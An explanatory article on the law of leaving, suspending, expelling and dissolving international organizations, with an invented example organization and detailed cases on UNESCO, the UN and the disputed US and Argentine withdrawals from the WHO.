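# Withdrawal, suspension and dissolution of international organizations

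## What do withdrawal, suspension, expulsion and dissolution mean?

An international organization is a body that states set up by treaty to do a shared job. Examples include the United Nations (UN), the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. A state can leave such a body (withdrawal). The other members can take away some of a state's rights (suspension) or remove it altogether (expulsion). The members can also end the organization itself (dissolution), after which someone has to pay its debts and find a home for its archives (liquidation). The obligations that remain afterwards differ in each case.

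### A legal person made by treaty

Lawyers have no generally accepted definition of an international organization, though they mostly agree on its core. In 2011 the International Law Commission (ILC), the UN's body of legal experts, settled on a short definition. An organization must be founded on a treaty or some other instrument under international law, and it must have its own international legal personality (reprinted in Centre for International Law, *2011 Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations*, 2011). The founding treaty may be called a charter, constitution, statute or convention, but the name makes no legal difference, and the term "constituent instrument" covers them all.

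August Reinisch, the Austrian law professor who leads the Commission's current work on the subject, distinguished international organizations from other bodies in a 2023 report for the United Nations. National law creates and governs charities and multinational companies, even those that work in many countries. Two states are enough to found an international organization, and its members need not all be states. The European Union, for example, is a founding member of the World Trade Organization.

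Legal personality means that international law treats the organization as a person separate from its members. It can make treaties, bring claims against states and be held responsible for its own wrongs. It can also claim immunity, which is protection from being sued in national courts. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, whether the UN could claim reparation from a government when one of its agents suffered injury on duty. In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the court found that the UN has legal personality and could make such a claim, unanimously for the damage to the UN and by 11 votes to 4 for the damage to the victim. It held that the UN could claim even against a state that was not a member, but added that the UN was not a super-state. Because an organization is a separate person, its debts,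 leases and staff contracts are its own, and a departing member does not take a share of the organization with it.

The Commission's drafters have since added a requirement that an organization have an organ that can express "a will distinct from that of its members", in the wording that Paparinskis (2023) presented as chair of the drafting committee in *Settlement of international disputes to which international organizations are parties*. Some of his colleagues objected that legal personality was already the crucial element and that "distinct" and "will" were unclear, and the text was a compromise. The Commission adopted the guidelines that contain it on first reading on 29 May 2026, according to the University of Vienna's *ILC Guidelines on settlement of dispute to which International Organizations are parties* (2026). The addition matters quite a lot for discipline, because a body with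 no will of its own would just be its members meeting together, and it could hardly do something that they had not agreed to.

### Organs and money

Most organizations have a plenary, an executive council and a secretariat, though the names vary. The constitution in WHO's *Basic documents* (2020) is fairly typical. The plenary is the organ in which every member sits. WHO's plenary, the World Health Assembly, meets every year, sets policy, approves the budget and appoints the director-general. Each member has one vote, however much it pays, and important decisions, such as amending the constitution, need two-thirds of the members present and voting.

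The executive council is the smaller organ that directs an organization's work between plenary sessions. In the WHO, this is the Executive Board, which has 34 members. The Assembly elects 34 countries for three-year terms, and each country chooses one member. The Board can take emergency measures, for example against an epidemic.

The secretariat is the international staff under the director-general. Article 37 forbids the staff to take instructions from any government, and each member promises not to try to influence them. The rule is meant to make the staff independent, and much of the trouble over restraint starts with it because independent staff can do things that members dislike.

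The Assembly also sets the scale that divides the budget among the members. The share a member legally owes is its assessed contribution, and a member that has not paid what is due is in arrears. Anything beyond that share is voluntary. The WHO may accept gifts with conditions if the Assembly or the Board finds the conditions acceptable and they fit the organization's objective and policies. A donor can therefore influence how its gift is used, and need not give again the next year.

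### Ten members and a volcano network

Suppose ten states, A to J, found a Volcano Organization to run a common network of sensors and publish eruption warnings. Its annual budget is $50 million, with $40 million from assessed contributions and $10 million from voluntary ones. A, the richest member, pays $10 million of the assessed contributions and $4 million of the voluntary ones. The secretariat has 200 staff, and the constituent instrument has a clause for each decision that follows.

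A decides to leave. Withdrawal is a member's own decision to end its membership, so the other members don't vote on it. A sends a written notice to the depositary, the government or official who receives formal notices under the treaty, and under this treaty the withdrawal takes effect a year later. During that year A is still a member, so it can vote and owes $10 million. After that, the nine remaining members have a budget of $36 million, 28 percent less than before. To replace A's assessed contribution alone, each of the nine would have to pay a third more. They will probably raise their dues a little, and the director-general will probably lay off some staff. A's nationals on the staff do not lose their jobs automatically, because they work for the organization and not for A.

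B has not paid its annual dues of $2 million for two years, and the plenary votes seven to three to stop B from voting and to stop sending it engineers. Suspension is the organization's decision to take away some or all of a member's rights without ending its membership. B therefore still owes dues every year, and if it misses another payment, its arrears rise from $4 million to $6 million while it has no vote. When it pays, the plenary can restore its rights. Article 7 of the WHO's constitution works in much the same way. The Assembly may suspend a member's voting privileges and services if the member fails to meet its financial obligations "or in other exceptional circumstances", and may restore them later.

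Then C falsifies its sensor readings, and eight of the other nine members vote to expel it. Expulsion is the organization's decision to end a state's membership against its will. It affects the budget much as a withdrawal does, because C stops owing new dues but still owes its earlier debts. But C had no say in the date, and to return it must apply for admission, whereas B needed only to recover its rights.

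Years later, satellites do the job better, and the members agree to close the organization. This is dissolution, the legal end of the organization itself. The members of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, dissolved it in 1946. An organization does not dissolve just because its members lose interest. If seven members had withdrawn, the Volcano Organization would still exist, with three members, a building they could not afford and all its old contracts, unless its treaty set a minimum number of members.

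Liquidation follows the decision to dissolve and involves settling staff, debts, property, archives and remaining duties. If the building and the cash come to $30 million, but severance pay, pensions and unpaid suppliers come to $33 million, somebody has to find the other $3 million. If the treaty has no rule for this, the members will have to negotiate one while creditors wait. The sensors and forty years of readings also need a new owner, which may be another organization. The WHO, for example, can take over the functions, resources and obligations of another body in its field by a two-thirds vote under Article 72 of its constitution.

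### When the treaty has no clause

Real treaties are patchier than the invented one. The WHO's constitution allows suspension and has no article at all on withdrawal, expulsion or dissolution.

Lawyers then turn to the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 treaty with rules on how states conclude, interpret and leave treaties. For international organizations, its rules are mostly defaults. Article 5, in the copy on the UN refugee agency's website, applies the Convention to constituent instruments "without prejudice to any relevant rules of the organization". If the Volcano treaty requires a year's notice, that requirement applies whatever the Convention's default. This seems sensible, because the ten members negotiated their clause for this body and planned their budgets around it, while the Convention's drafters were writing for treaties of every sort.

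In the ILC's 2011 articles, the "rules of the organization" include the treaty, the decisions and resolutions that the organization adopts under it, and the organization's "established practice". If the Volcano plenary had for thirty years let members take back a notice of withdrawal before it took effect, a lawyer could argue that the right to do so had become one of the rules, even though it was never written down.

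The Convention covers only treaties that states conclude after it has come into force for them, so it does not directly apply to the WHO's constitution, which dates from 1946. But judges have applied parts of the Convention as custom, meaning law that binds states through their general practice even without a treaty. The International Court of Justice did so in 1996, when it interpreted the WHO's constitution using a rule from the Convention that it regarded as customary. It is less clear that all of the Convention's default rules on leaving a treaty are customary.

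### Who disciplines whom

People often confuse two kinds of discipline. An organization can discipline a member by suspending or expelling it, and members can discipline an organization by refusing its budget, replacing its director-general, amending its treaty, leaving it or dissolving it.

The organization's powers over a member are the more formal of the two. A clause usually states the grounds for using them and the majority required. Under the ILC's 2011 articles, an organization may not take countermeasures against a member for breaking the organization's own rules unless those rules provide for them. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that the law excuses because it responds to the other side's breach. If the Volcano treaty had lacked a suspension clause, the plenary could not have taken away B's vote as a countermeasure for its unpaid dues. The articles are the work of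 experts and not a treaty in force, so a state may dispute them, but they are the natural starting point.

Members have no comparable procedure for disciplining an organization. The WHO's constitution, for example, has an article for suspending a member but none for suspending the Secretariat. Members can instead use their ordinary powers as discipline. The Assembly reviews and approves the activities of the Board and the director-general, and it approves the budget. A single member has fewer options. It can leave, which protects that member but may not stop the organization from acting on everyone else. It can also withhold its assessed contribution in protest, but then it falls into arrears and the organization may suspend it.

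Another difficulty is that the plenary consists of the members. If seven of the ten states vote for a new programme and three call it an abuse, the three will describe the dispute as one between the members and the organization, while the seven will say that a minority lost a vote. Any proposal to let "the members" restrain an organization must therefore specify how many of them have to agree.

### Ultra vires and overreach

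The Volcano treaty lets the secretariat run sensors and publish warnings. One summer the director-general orders all ten members to close their airports. No clause gives the secretariat that power, so the order is ultra vires, a Latin term for an act beyond the powers that the constituent instrument gives. Now suppose that the director-general instead puts a quiet mountain in H on the highest alert during the tourist season because H opposed the budget. The secretariat has the power to publish warnings, but this is still overreach, which covers both action outside the mandate and the use of lawful powers for ends that the members did not agree to.

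To find the limits of an organization's powers, one looks first at its constitution, according to the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). The World Health Assembly had asked the Court whether a state that used nuclear weapons would break international law, given the effects on health and the environment. The Court declined to answer, by 11 votes to 3. The UN's summary, *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996), gives the Court's reasoning. States have general competence, while an organization has only the powers that its founders gave it for their common purposes, which the Court called the principle of speciality. The Court also accepted implied powers, which a treaty does not mention but which the organization needs to reach its objectives. It found that the World Health Organization's functions included treating the victims of a nuclear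 attack but not ruling on the attack's legality.

The dissenting judges thought this was too narrow. Judge Weeramantry argued that prevention is part of any health authority's work and that the WHO needed the legal answer for that purpose. Almost any treaty with a broad objective leaves room for this sort of disagreement over implied powers. The case also shows that a plenary organ, as well as a secretariat, can exceed an organization's powers. The WHO's plenary voted for the request even though, as Judge Oda noted, the organization's own legal counsel had repeatedly warned that the WHO was not competent to make it.

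Under Article 8 of the ILC's articles, an ultra vires act still counts as the organization's own if the official who exceeded their authority was acting in an official capacity and within the organization's overall functions. So the Volcano Organization would probably have trouble disowning the airport order. Airlines that lost money because of the order might still be unable to sue in national courts, since the organization could have immunity. Under the ILC's 2026 guidelines, immunity exists to protect an organization's independent and effective functioning. The guidelines also tell organizations to provide other ways of settling disputes with private parties, as Fife (2026) explained to the Commission in *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties*.

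Some proposals for an international AI agency would have it inspect AI developers and set rules for them, while others would have it own the computers and models itself. If states created such an agency and it overreached, who could discipline or dissolve it?

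## When may a state leave an international organization?

Whether a state may leave an international organization, and how long leaving takes, depends first on the organization's constituent instrument. The rules differ greatly from one instrument to another.

### Exit clauses

The International Monetary Fund is about the easiest large organization to leave. A member's withdrawal takes effect on the day its written notice reaches the Fund's head office. The World Bank's founding agreement works the same way, according to a survey of such clauses in the law review article *Termination of Membership in the United Nations* (1960). The Fund and the former member settle their accounts afterwards.

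UNESCO also requires only notice, but the notice period is longer. Under Article II(6) of UNESCO's *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), a member notifies the director-general and need not give reasons. The notice takes effect "on 31 December of the year following that during which the notice was given", and the member must still pay whatever it owes on that date. The original constitution of 1945 had no such clause until the General Conference, UNESCO's plenary, added it in 1954.

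The United States gave notice of its withdrawal from UNESCO on 22 July 2025. The U.S. State Department (2025) put the end of its membership at 31 December 2026, a little over seventeen months later. Notice on any other day in 2025 would have led to the same date, because withdrawal takes effect on 31 December of the year following the notice. The wait would have been exactly a year if the United States had given notice on 31 December 2025. Notice in January 2026 would have kept it in UNESCO until 31 December 2027, with another year's assessed contribution to pay.

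In 1995 the General Conference voted to replace this rule with a fixed notice period of 24 months and to charge a departing member only for the part of its last year that it stayed. The change comes into force only when two-thirds of the members accept it, and they have not done so. Under the amended rule, the American notice would have run until 22 July 2027.

Article 1(3) of the League of Nations Covenant, as published on the UN Geneva website, let a member leave after two years' notice if it had fulfilled "all its international obligations and all its obligations under this Covenant". Taken literally, this condition would have prevented states that were breaking the League's rules from leaving. But the Covenant did not say who would judge whether a state had met it. Japan gave notice in March 1933, a month after the Assembly had refused to accept its seizure of Manchuria, and two years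 later the League treated it as no longer a member.

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) once had a narrower condition of this kind. A member could give notice after four years, and the notice took effect a year later if the member had paid its contributions. *Article XIX. Withdrawal*, in the legal database Garant, reproduces the present text, which keeps both periods but no longer makes payment a condition. Instead, the member owes its dues for the whole calendar year in which it leaves. This is probably the better design, because when payment is a condition, a state that refuses to pay formally remains a member but neither contributes nor attends.

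Treaties on weapons tend to require a departing state to give a reason. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, allows a state to leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. The text of Article XVI is on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Duration and Withdrawal* page. The state must give 90 days' notice to all the other parties, the Executive Council, the depositary and the UN Security Council, and must describe the events. The clause forces the state to explain itself to the governments most likely to object and gives them three months to respond, but it does not really set a legal test that the state could fail, since the state makes the decision itself.

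A notice that arrived on 22 July 2025 would have had quite different results under these clauses:

| Treaty | Condition | Membership would end on |
|---|---|---|
| International Monetary Fund | None | 22 July 2025 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Statement of extraordinary events | 20 October 2025 |
| FAO constitution | Four years' membership | 22 July 2026 |
| UNESCO constitution | None | 31 December 2026 |
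| League Covenant (had it still applied) | All obligations fulfilled | 22 July 2027 |

### Treaties without an exit clause

Suppose the drafters of the Volcano Organization's treaty had forgotten to include an exit clause, and A, its richest member, wanted to leave. A's lawyers would start with Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, which lets a party leave in conformity with the treaty or at any time with the consent of all the parties. Without an exit clause, A would need the consent of the other nine members to leave under Article 54, and any one of them could refuse.

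They would then turn to Article 56, which presumes that a party may not leave a treaty that has no exit clause. A could overcome the presumption by showing that the parties intended to allow withdrawal, perhaps from the records of the negotiations, or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. Even then, A would have to give at least twelve months' notice, so a notice on 1 March 2027 could not end its membership before 1 March 2028. Article 65 also gives the other parties normally at least three months to object. If one of them did, they would all have to seek a peaceful settlement.

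The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), from which the Convention grew, contained only the exception for intention. Some members of the Commission thought that certain treaties, such as treaties of alliance, should also carry an implied right to leave on reasonable notice unless something indicated otherwise. The majority thought that a treaty's character was only one piece of evidence about what its parties had intended. States added the exception for the nature of the treaty at the conference that adopted the Convention. The Commission chose twelve months' notice because treaties of indefinite length used that period more often than six months, and because it wanted to protect the parties that stayed.

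The main disagreement is over whether an organization's founding treaty, by its nature, implies a right to leave. Those who think it does usually begin with sovereignty, arguing that a state that joined by consent should be able to take its consent back. They also point to state practice. According to a United Nations record of the debate, Humphrey Waldock, who prepared the Commission's drafts, told his colleagues that studying this practice had moved him further towards an implied right than he had expected.

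I think a better argument is that a member that could never leave would have accepted rules that did not exist when it joined. A boundary treaty settles a line once, but an organization goes on making decisions for decades. In some organizations, a majority can amend the constituent instrument and bind the members that voted against the amendment.

But states also exercise their sovereignty when they bind themselves. If sovereignty alone gave them a right to leave, no treaty would bind them, not even a peace treaty. The founders of the FAO and the International Civil Aviation Organization included exit clauses in the 1940s, so the lack of one in other treaties of that time looks deliberate. In 1958 a conference on the law of the sea rejected proposals to put exit clauses in its conventions, by 32 votes to 12 in one case and 25 to 6 in another. The Commission warned against reading too much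 into those votes, partly because the Genocide Convention and the 1949 Geneva Conventions do allow exit.

McLachlan (2019), in *The Assault on International Adjudication and the Limits of Withdrawal*, argued that withdrawal by its nature affects the other parties and that they have a collective interest in limiting it. He was writing about international courts, but the argument also applies to any organization whose members plan and pay for things together.

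Past practice helps the departing state's case less than it first appears to. Organizations do not force members to return, but that may only show that they can't. Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland announced that they were leaving UNESCO in 1952 and 1953, before UNESCO had a withdrawal clause, and resumed their places in 1954 without applying for readmission. Völkerrechtsblog's *Can the US Leave the WHO?* (2026) argues that the drafters of the WHO's constitution, which also has no withdrawal clause, contemplated withdrawal only over an unacceptable amendment. The argument from changing rules supports roughly that right, but it less easily supports a right to leave at any time and for any reason.

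### Leaving the United Nations

The UN Charter provides for expulsion but not withdrawal. The governments that wrote the first proposals left withdrawal out on purpose, and the fifty states that met in San Francisco in 1945 to finish the Charter debated it at length. Uruguay proposed to forbid withdrawal, while other delegations wanted an express right to leave. *Termination of Membership in the United Nations* reports that everyone on the subcommittee agreed that members would have the right to withdraw unless the Charter took it away.

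The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of the Sixty-Seventh Meeting of the United States Delegation* (1945) cast doubt on the extent of that agreement. Senator Tom Connally wanted a plain withdrawal clause, since an unwilling member would be of little help. Leo Pasvolsky, a State Department official, thought that any clause would weaken the organization. John Foster Dulles, later secretary of state, wanted to allow exit only on adequate grounds, for example if the UN became an instrument of oppression or failed to keep the peace. The department's legal adviser, Green Hackworth, asked who would decide whether a state had such grounds. Dulles thought the question irrelevant. When Connally asked what would happen if the UN disagreed with a departing state, Dulles replied that the state could leave unless the other members were prepared to use force to keep it in.

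The conference recorded a declaration on withdrawal instead of adding a clause to the Charter. The declaration called continued cooperation the highest duty of members, but said the UN did not intend to force a member to stay if it felt compelled by exceptional circumstances to withdraw. It also said a member would not have to remain if an amendment it had not accepted changed its rights and obligations.

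Connally had complained that such a statement would have no legal force, but it is good evidence of what the parties intended, which is what Article 56 requires. A UN member can therefore probably leave in exceptional circumstances. The declaration did not appoint anyone else to judge those circumstances, so in practice the member will judge them itself. Schwelb (1967), in *Withdrawal from the United Nations the Indonesian Intermezzo*, was less comfortable with this arrangement and wrote that the gap in the Charter had caused "uncertainty, confusion and controversy".

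Schwelb wrote just after the only case in which a member has told the UN that it was leaving. Indonesia was in an armed conflict with its new neighbour Malaysia, which took a seat on the Security Council in January 1965. That month, Indonesia told the secretary-general, U Thant, that it was withdrawing. He noted the decision and said he hoped Indonesia would resume full cooperation. The Secretariat took down Indonesia's flag and nameplate.

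Over the following year President Sukarno lost power to the army. In September 1966 the new government sent a telegram saying it would resume full cooperation with the UN. A state that has left the UN must apply for membership like any other, which requires a recommendation from the Security Council and a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly. Indonesia did not go through this procedure. The president of the Assembly told the members that Indonesia seemed to regard its absence as a pause in cooperation, and that the organization could take the same view. Nobody objected, and the Indonesian delegates took their seats. Indonesia agreed to pay part of its contributions for the period of its absence. This does not fully fit either withdrawal or continued membership, because a former member would have owed nothing and a continuing member the full amount.

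A notice period does not explain the result, because even a twelve-month period would have ended in January 1966, eight months before the telegram. The members chose the reading that made Indonesia's return easiest. The case shows that a state can stay away from the UN without penalty, but it is weak authority on whether a state can lawfully leave, since both sides eventually denied that Indonesia had left.

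### Who decides inside the state

The other members are mainly concerned with who signed the notice. Under Article 67 of the Vienna Convention, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can sign without showing any further authority. National law separately determines whether that person may act alone, and courts have reached different conclusions on this.

After the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, the British government planned to give notice of withdrawal under the royal prerogative, the powers that ministers exercise without an act of Parliament. Gina Miller challenged this in court, and in January 2017 the UK Supreme Court ruled by 8 to 3 that ministers needed Parliament's authority, because Parliament had given effect to people's rights under EU law and only Parliament could remove them. The dissenting judges argued that Parliament had only given effect to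 whatever EU law applied to Britain at a given time, so leaving the EU treaties would not alter the statute.

The majority accepted that ministers can generally end treaties without Parliament's approval. *Miller* therefore limits a government's power to withdraw when a treaty has become a source of domestic law, as the EU treaties had, and has much less bearing on withdrawal from an ordinary agency such as UNESCO. The judgment delayed withdrawal only slightly, because Parliament passed a short act and the government gave notice on 29 March, about nine weeks later.

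In October 2016 South Africa's government gave notice, without first asking Parliament, that it was leaving the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for crimes such as genocide. In February 2017 the High Court in Pretoria held the notice unconstitutional and invalid. South Africa's constitution requires Parliament to approve most treaties before they bind the country, and the judges reasoned that the government needed the same approval to leave one. They ordered the government to revoke the notice, which it did in March.

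McLachlan welcomes this role for national courts because governments can invoke popular democracy to disguise executive power that no law restrains. That seems right for South Africa, where the government had not asked the elected legislature for approval. A parliamentary vote is a weaker restraint when the government has a loyal majority.

In the United States, it remains unsettled whether the president can end a treaty without Congress. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to consent to a treaty but has no rule for ending one. When President Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan on his own, members of Congress sued. The Supreme Court dismissed *Goldwater v. Carter* in 1979 without deciding who was right. Four justices thought the dispute was a political question that courts should not answer, and a fifth thought the case was premature because Congress had not yet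 confronted the president.

Presidents have continued to act alone. Congress authorized American membership of UNESCO by joint resolution in 1946, but administrations gave notice of withdrawal in 1983, 2017 and 2025 without asking Congress. In 2023 Congress barred the president from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. It is still disputed whether Congress can constitutionally bind a president in this way.

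### Taking back a notice

Article 68 of the Vienna Convention allows a state to revoke a notice of withdrawal at any time before it takes effect. The long notice periods in some exit clauses therefore give a state time to reconsider, for example after a change of government. A member of the International Monetary Fund does not have this time, because its withdrawal takes effect when the Fund receives the notice.

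Hungary retracted its notice of withdrawal from the International Criminal Court four days before it would have taken effect. Viktor Orbán's government gave the notice on 2 June 2025, and under the court's statute it would take effect a year later, as the depositary recorded in the United Nations' *Hungary* (2025). Orbán lost the election in April 2026. On 22 May the new government instructed its foreign minister to retract the notice and prepared a bill to repeal the act of parliament that had approved it, according to *Megjelent a határozat* (2026) on the Hungarian news site 24.hu. RBC-Ukraine's *Hungary reverses Orbán-era plan to leave International Criminal Court* (2026) reported that parliament passed the repeal by 133 votes to 37, with 5 abstentions. The retraction took effect on 29 May, according to the depositary's notice in the United Nations' *Hungary* (2026).

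NPWJ (2026), from the campaign group No Peace Without Justice, pointed out that a formal message to the UN secretary-general would be enough to cancel Hungary's withdrawal internationally, as it had been for The Gambia in 2017 after a change of president. Hungary's lawmakers also had to act because they had approved the withdrawal.

A state that has given notice to leave the European Union may revoke it without the other members' agreement until its departure takes effect, provided that the revocation is unequivocal and unconditional. The EU's Court of Justice held this in *Wightman* (2018), a case about Brexit. The EU's institutions had argued that the other members must agree. They feared that a state could otherwise give notice, bargain, retract and give notice again to restart the negotiating period.

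North Korea's treatment of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows why those two conditions matter. Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty has an extraordinary-events clause, and it requires three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and "suspended" it in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it declared the suspension over and announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. If the 1993 statement had revoked the notice, North Korea had to give another three months' notice. The parties have never agreed on North Korea's status under the treaty.

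The United States has treated its notices of withdrawal from UNESCO as revocable. Its letter of 20 December 1984, reprinted in *The United States Withdrawal from UNESCO* (1984), confirmed the withdrawal because the country lacked evidence that might have led it to "rescind or modify" the notice. If such notices are revocable, the United States can retract its 2025 notice until the end of December 2026. After that it would have to rejoin, though UNESCO's constitution gives every UN member a right to membership.

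## Have the United States and Argentina left the World Health Organization?

The United States considers that it left the World Health Organization (WHO) on 22 January 2026, and Argentina considers that it left on 17 March. Both have largely stopped taking part. But the WHO's constitution has no article on withdrawal, and the other members have not accepted either exit. The United States probably legally remains a member until it pays its dues. Argentina's position is less certain, because in May 2026 the other members chose not to settle it.

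### Why the constitution has no exit clause

Representatives of sixty-one states signed the constitution in New York in July 1946. WHO's *Summary Report on Proceedings, Minutes and Final Acts* (1948) records that withdrawal came up in the debate over amendments. India wanted an amendment to bind only the members that ratified it. The drafters instead made an amendment binding on every member once two-thirds of the Assembly have voted for it and two-thirds of the members have accepted it. To satisfy India, they put a declaration in the record that a member "is not bound to remain in the Organization" if an amendment that it cannot accept changes its rights and obligations. The founders of the United Nations had recorded a similar declaration a year earlier.

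The drafters are unlikely to have forgotten about withdrawal when they wrote the WHO constitution. The same conference drew up a protocol to dissolve an older health body that the WHO was to absorb, the Office International d'Hygiène Publique, so the lawyers had to work through that body's exit rules. Its founding agreement of 1907 renewed itself every seven years, and a state could leave by giving notice a year before a period ended.

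In Health Policy Watch's *Member States to discuss US withdrawal from WHO*, WHO lawyer Steven Solomon said the founders left a withdrawal clause out of the organization's constitution because they understood the long struggle against the international spread of disease and wanted a truly universal organization. Solomon was defending his employer's position, but the 1946 record is consistent with his explanation.

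### The American condition

The US Congress did not want the country to join an organization it could not leave. In a joint resolution of June 1948, Congress approved membership but kept the right to leave on a year's notice, provided that the country's financial obligations "shall be met in full for the Organization's current fiscal year". An early Senate draft had set the notice period at 90 days.

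President Harry Truman accepted the constitution subject to the resolution, and the United States deposited its acceptance on 21 June 1948, according to the notes to the American treaty-series text of WHO's *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946). The first World Health Assembly approved the acceptance unanimously. The United States is therefore the only member with an express right to leave.

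### The inactive members

In 1949 and 1950 seven Soviet-bloc states, including the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, told the WHO that they no longer considered themselves members. Only a few claimed a legal right to leave, according to Just Security's *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?* (2026). The World Health Assembly did not accept the notices. In 1950 it resolved that it would always welcome the states' full cooperation and did not think further action desirable at that stage.

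The WHO then treated the seven as "inactive members", a category that does not exist in its constitution. When they resumed work some years later, they did not have to apply for admission. The Assembly asked them for a "token payment" for the years of inactivity, a fraction of the dues they had missed.

Both sides in the current dispute can use this history, because the returning states paid only part of their dues for the years they were away, which fits neither withdrawal nor ordinary membership. This compromise avoided a legal ruling and let them return at little cost. Indonesia made a similar part payment when it returned to the United Nations in 1966.

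### The notices of 2020 and 2025

The United States first gave notice of withdrawal during the COVID-19 pandemic, in a letter of 6 July 2020 that would have ended its membership a year later. Joe Biden retracted the notice on 20 January 2021, the day he became president, as the depositary recorded in the United Nations' *United States of America* (2021). The retraction made it unnecessary to decide whether the country had to pay before leaving.

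Donald Trump announced a second withdrawal when he returned to office on 20 January 2025. He accused the WHO of handling health crises badly, covering up China's responsibility for the pandemic and charging the United States too much. The notice reached the depositary, the UN secretary-general, two days later. According to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), the withdrawal "would take effect" on 22 January 2026 under the 1948 resolution. The government also stopped paying its assessed contributions and its voluntary ones, which had historically made up most American funding for the WHO.

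Argentina followed in March. Its foreign minister, Gerardo Werthein, wrote that the country would leave under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties one year after the UN secretary-general received his letter, which arrived on 17 March 2025. WHO's *Collaboration within the United Nations system and with other intergovernmental organizations* (2025) reprints the letter and summarizes the UN legal counsel's response. She wrote that WHO's constitution had no provision on withdrawal and that there was no identical precedent. She added that the secretary-general, as depositary, could not determine whether to accept the notice and would be guided by the World Health Assembly.

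The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, thought members had too little time to prepare before the May 2025 Assembly. He proposed that the Executive Board consider both cases early in 2026 and report to the next Assembly. The one-year notice period for the American withdrawal would have ended by then.

On the day the United States said its withdrawal took effect, the secretaries of state and health, Marco Rubio and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., complained that the WHO would not hand over the American flag from outside its headquarters because it had not approved the withdrawal. They also objected to the WHO's claim for money, as Völkerrechtsblog recounts. In a note attached to its references to the United States, the WHO stated that any display of the country's flag was "without prejudice" to what its governing bodies might decide.

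### Must the United States pay first?

In a legal report to the Board in January 2026, Tedros concluded that members have no general right to withdraw, but he treated the United States as a special case. He left open whether the United States must pay before it can leave, and which year the "current fiscal year" is.

Whether the United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026 depends on whether paying what it owed was a condition of withdrawal or is only a debt. If it was a condition, the country is still a member. Treaties can use either rule. The treaty of the Food and Agriculture Organization once made payment a condition of exit and now treats it as a debt of the departing member.

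Just Security's contributors argue that payment is a condition of withdrawal, because the words "provided, however" come directly after the right to withdraw and limit it, and the Assembly accepted the right only on those terms. They also quote the chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, who explained at a hearing in July 1947 that withdrawal "includes an obligation to pay our assessments" for the current year. The clause was meant to keep the United States from suddenly upsetting the WHO's finances, as its exit without payment has now done.

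The senator's words support this argument less than they seem to, because he spoke of an obligation to pay, and a state can have that obligation without its membership depending on payment. The United States could also argue that Congress wanted a reliable way to leave, and that a right to withdraw is not very reliable if it lapses whenever a bill is disputed.

Even if the proviso only created a debt, it may not have duplicated a member's existing duty to pay dues. The constitution has no rule on leaving, and therefore none on what a member owes for the year in which it leaves. The proviso could have been there to stop the United States from paying for only part of that year.

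On balance, the case for treating payment as a condition of withdrawal is stronger. Lawyers normally use "provided" to limit what comes before it, and the United States could have removed the uncertainty by paying. Tedros took this view in April 2026, when he told reporters that the withdrawal depended on two conditions and that the arrears were still unpaid (Dawn, *Departing US still owes money, says WHO chief*, 2026). But the wording is unclear enough that his own legal report had treated the matter as a question.

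The size of the debt is also in dispute, with published figures of about $133 million, $260 million and $280 million. Most of the gap seems to come from currency, because the WHO bills its larger contributors half in dollars and half in Swiss francs. Just Security's $133 million consists of $65 million for each of 2024 and 2025 and a little over $3 million from 2023. Health Policy Watch put the full dues for 2024 and 2025 at $260.6 million. Half of that is $130.3 million, or about $65 million a year, so the $133 million almost certainly leaves out the dues billed in francs.

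The $280 million comes from Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* (2026). It probably includes the remainder from 2023 and uses a later exchange rate, at which the francs are worth more dollars. The best figure for the 2024 and 2025 dues, as the WHO billed them, is therefore about $260 million.

The amount the United States would have to pay to leave depends on the meaning of "current fiscal year". If it means the year of the notice, 2025, the amount is about $130 million. If it means the year of departure, 2026, it is probably about $155 million, because the dollar half of the 2026 bill was a little over $77 million. If the United States must pay everything it owed up to the end of 2025, the amount is more than $260 million. Just Security's contributors favour this last reading as a minimum. They found no discussion of the point in the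 records of 1947 and 1948, and the WHO now budgets for two years at a time, which makes the phrase even harder to apply.

### Can Argentina rely on the Vienna Convention?

Argentina never reserved a right to leave the WHO, so it has to find one in general treaty law. According to Think Global Health (2026), it relies on Articles 54 and 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Because the WHO constitution is older than the Convention, Argentina can use Article 56 only if the article is also customary law. Even then, Argentina must show either that the founders intended to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

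Some evidence supports the view that members may leave the organization. The 1946 conference accepted that a member need not stay after certain amendments. Two years later the Assembly approved, without a dissenting vote, an American right to leave, so the early members evidently thought that exit was compatible with a universal health organization. The Soviet-bloc states did not have to pay their full dues for the years they were away, which suggests that the members did not regard them as ordinary members during that time. Argentina also gave the twelve months' notice that Article 56 requires.

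But most of this evidence better supports Tedros's position. The declaration on amendments would have had little purpose if members could leave at will, and Argentina was not leaving over an amendment. Congress would have had less reason to reserve a right that every member already had, although it may just have wanted certainty. The Assembly also declined to accept the Soviet-bloc notices. For these reasons Tedros advised the Board that Argentina's notice "should not be accepted as effective".

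Argentina's government also appeals to sovereignty. Sigrid Kranawetter, the WHO's director for governing bodies, replied that a state gives up no sovereignty by accepting the WHO's constitution and can stop engaging at any time, according to BSS's *WHO members note Argentina's withdrawal letter* (2026), an AFP report. She is right that the WHO cannot make a government attend meetings, but members do take on a duty to pay, and under the WHO's interpretation of the law an inactive member would keep running up dues.

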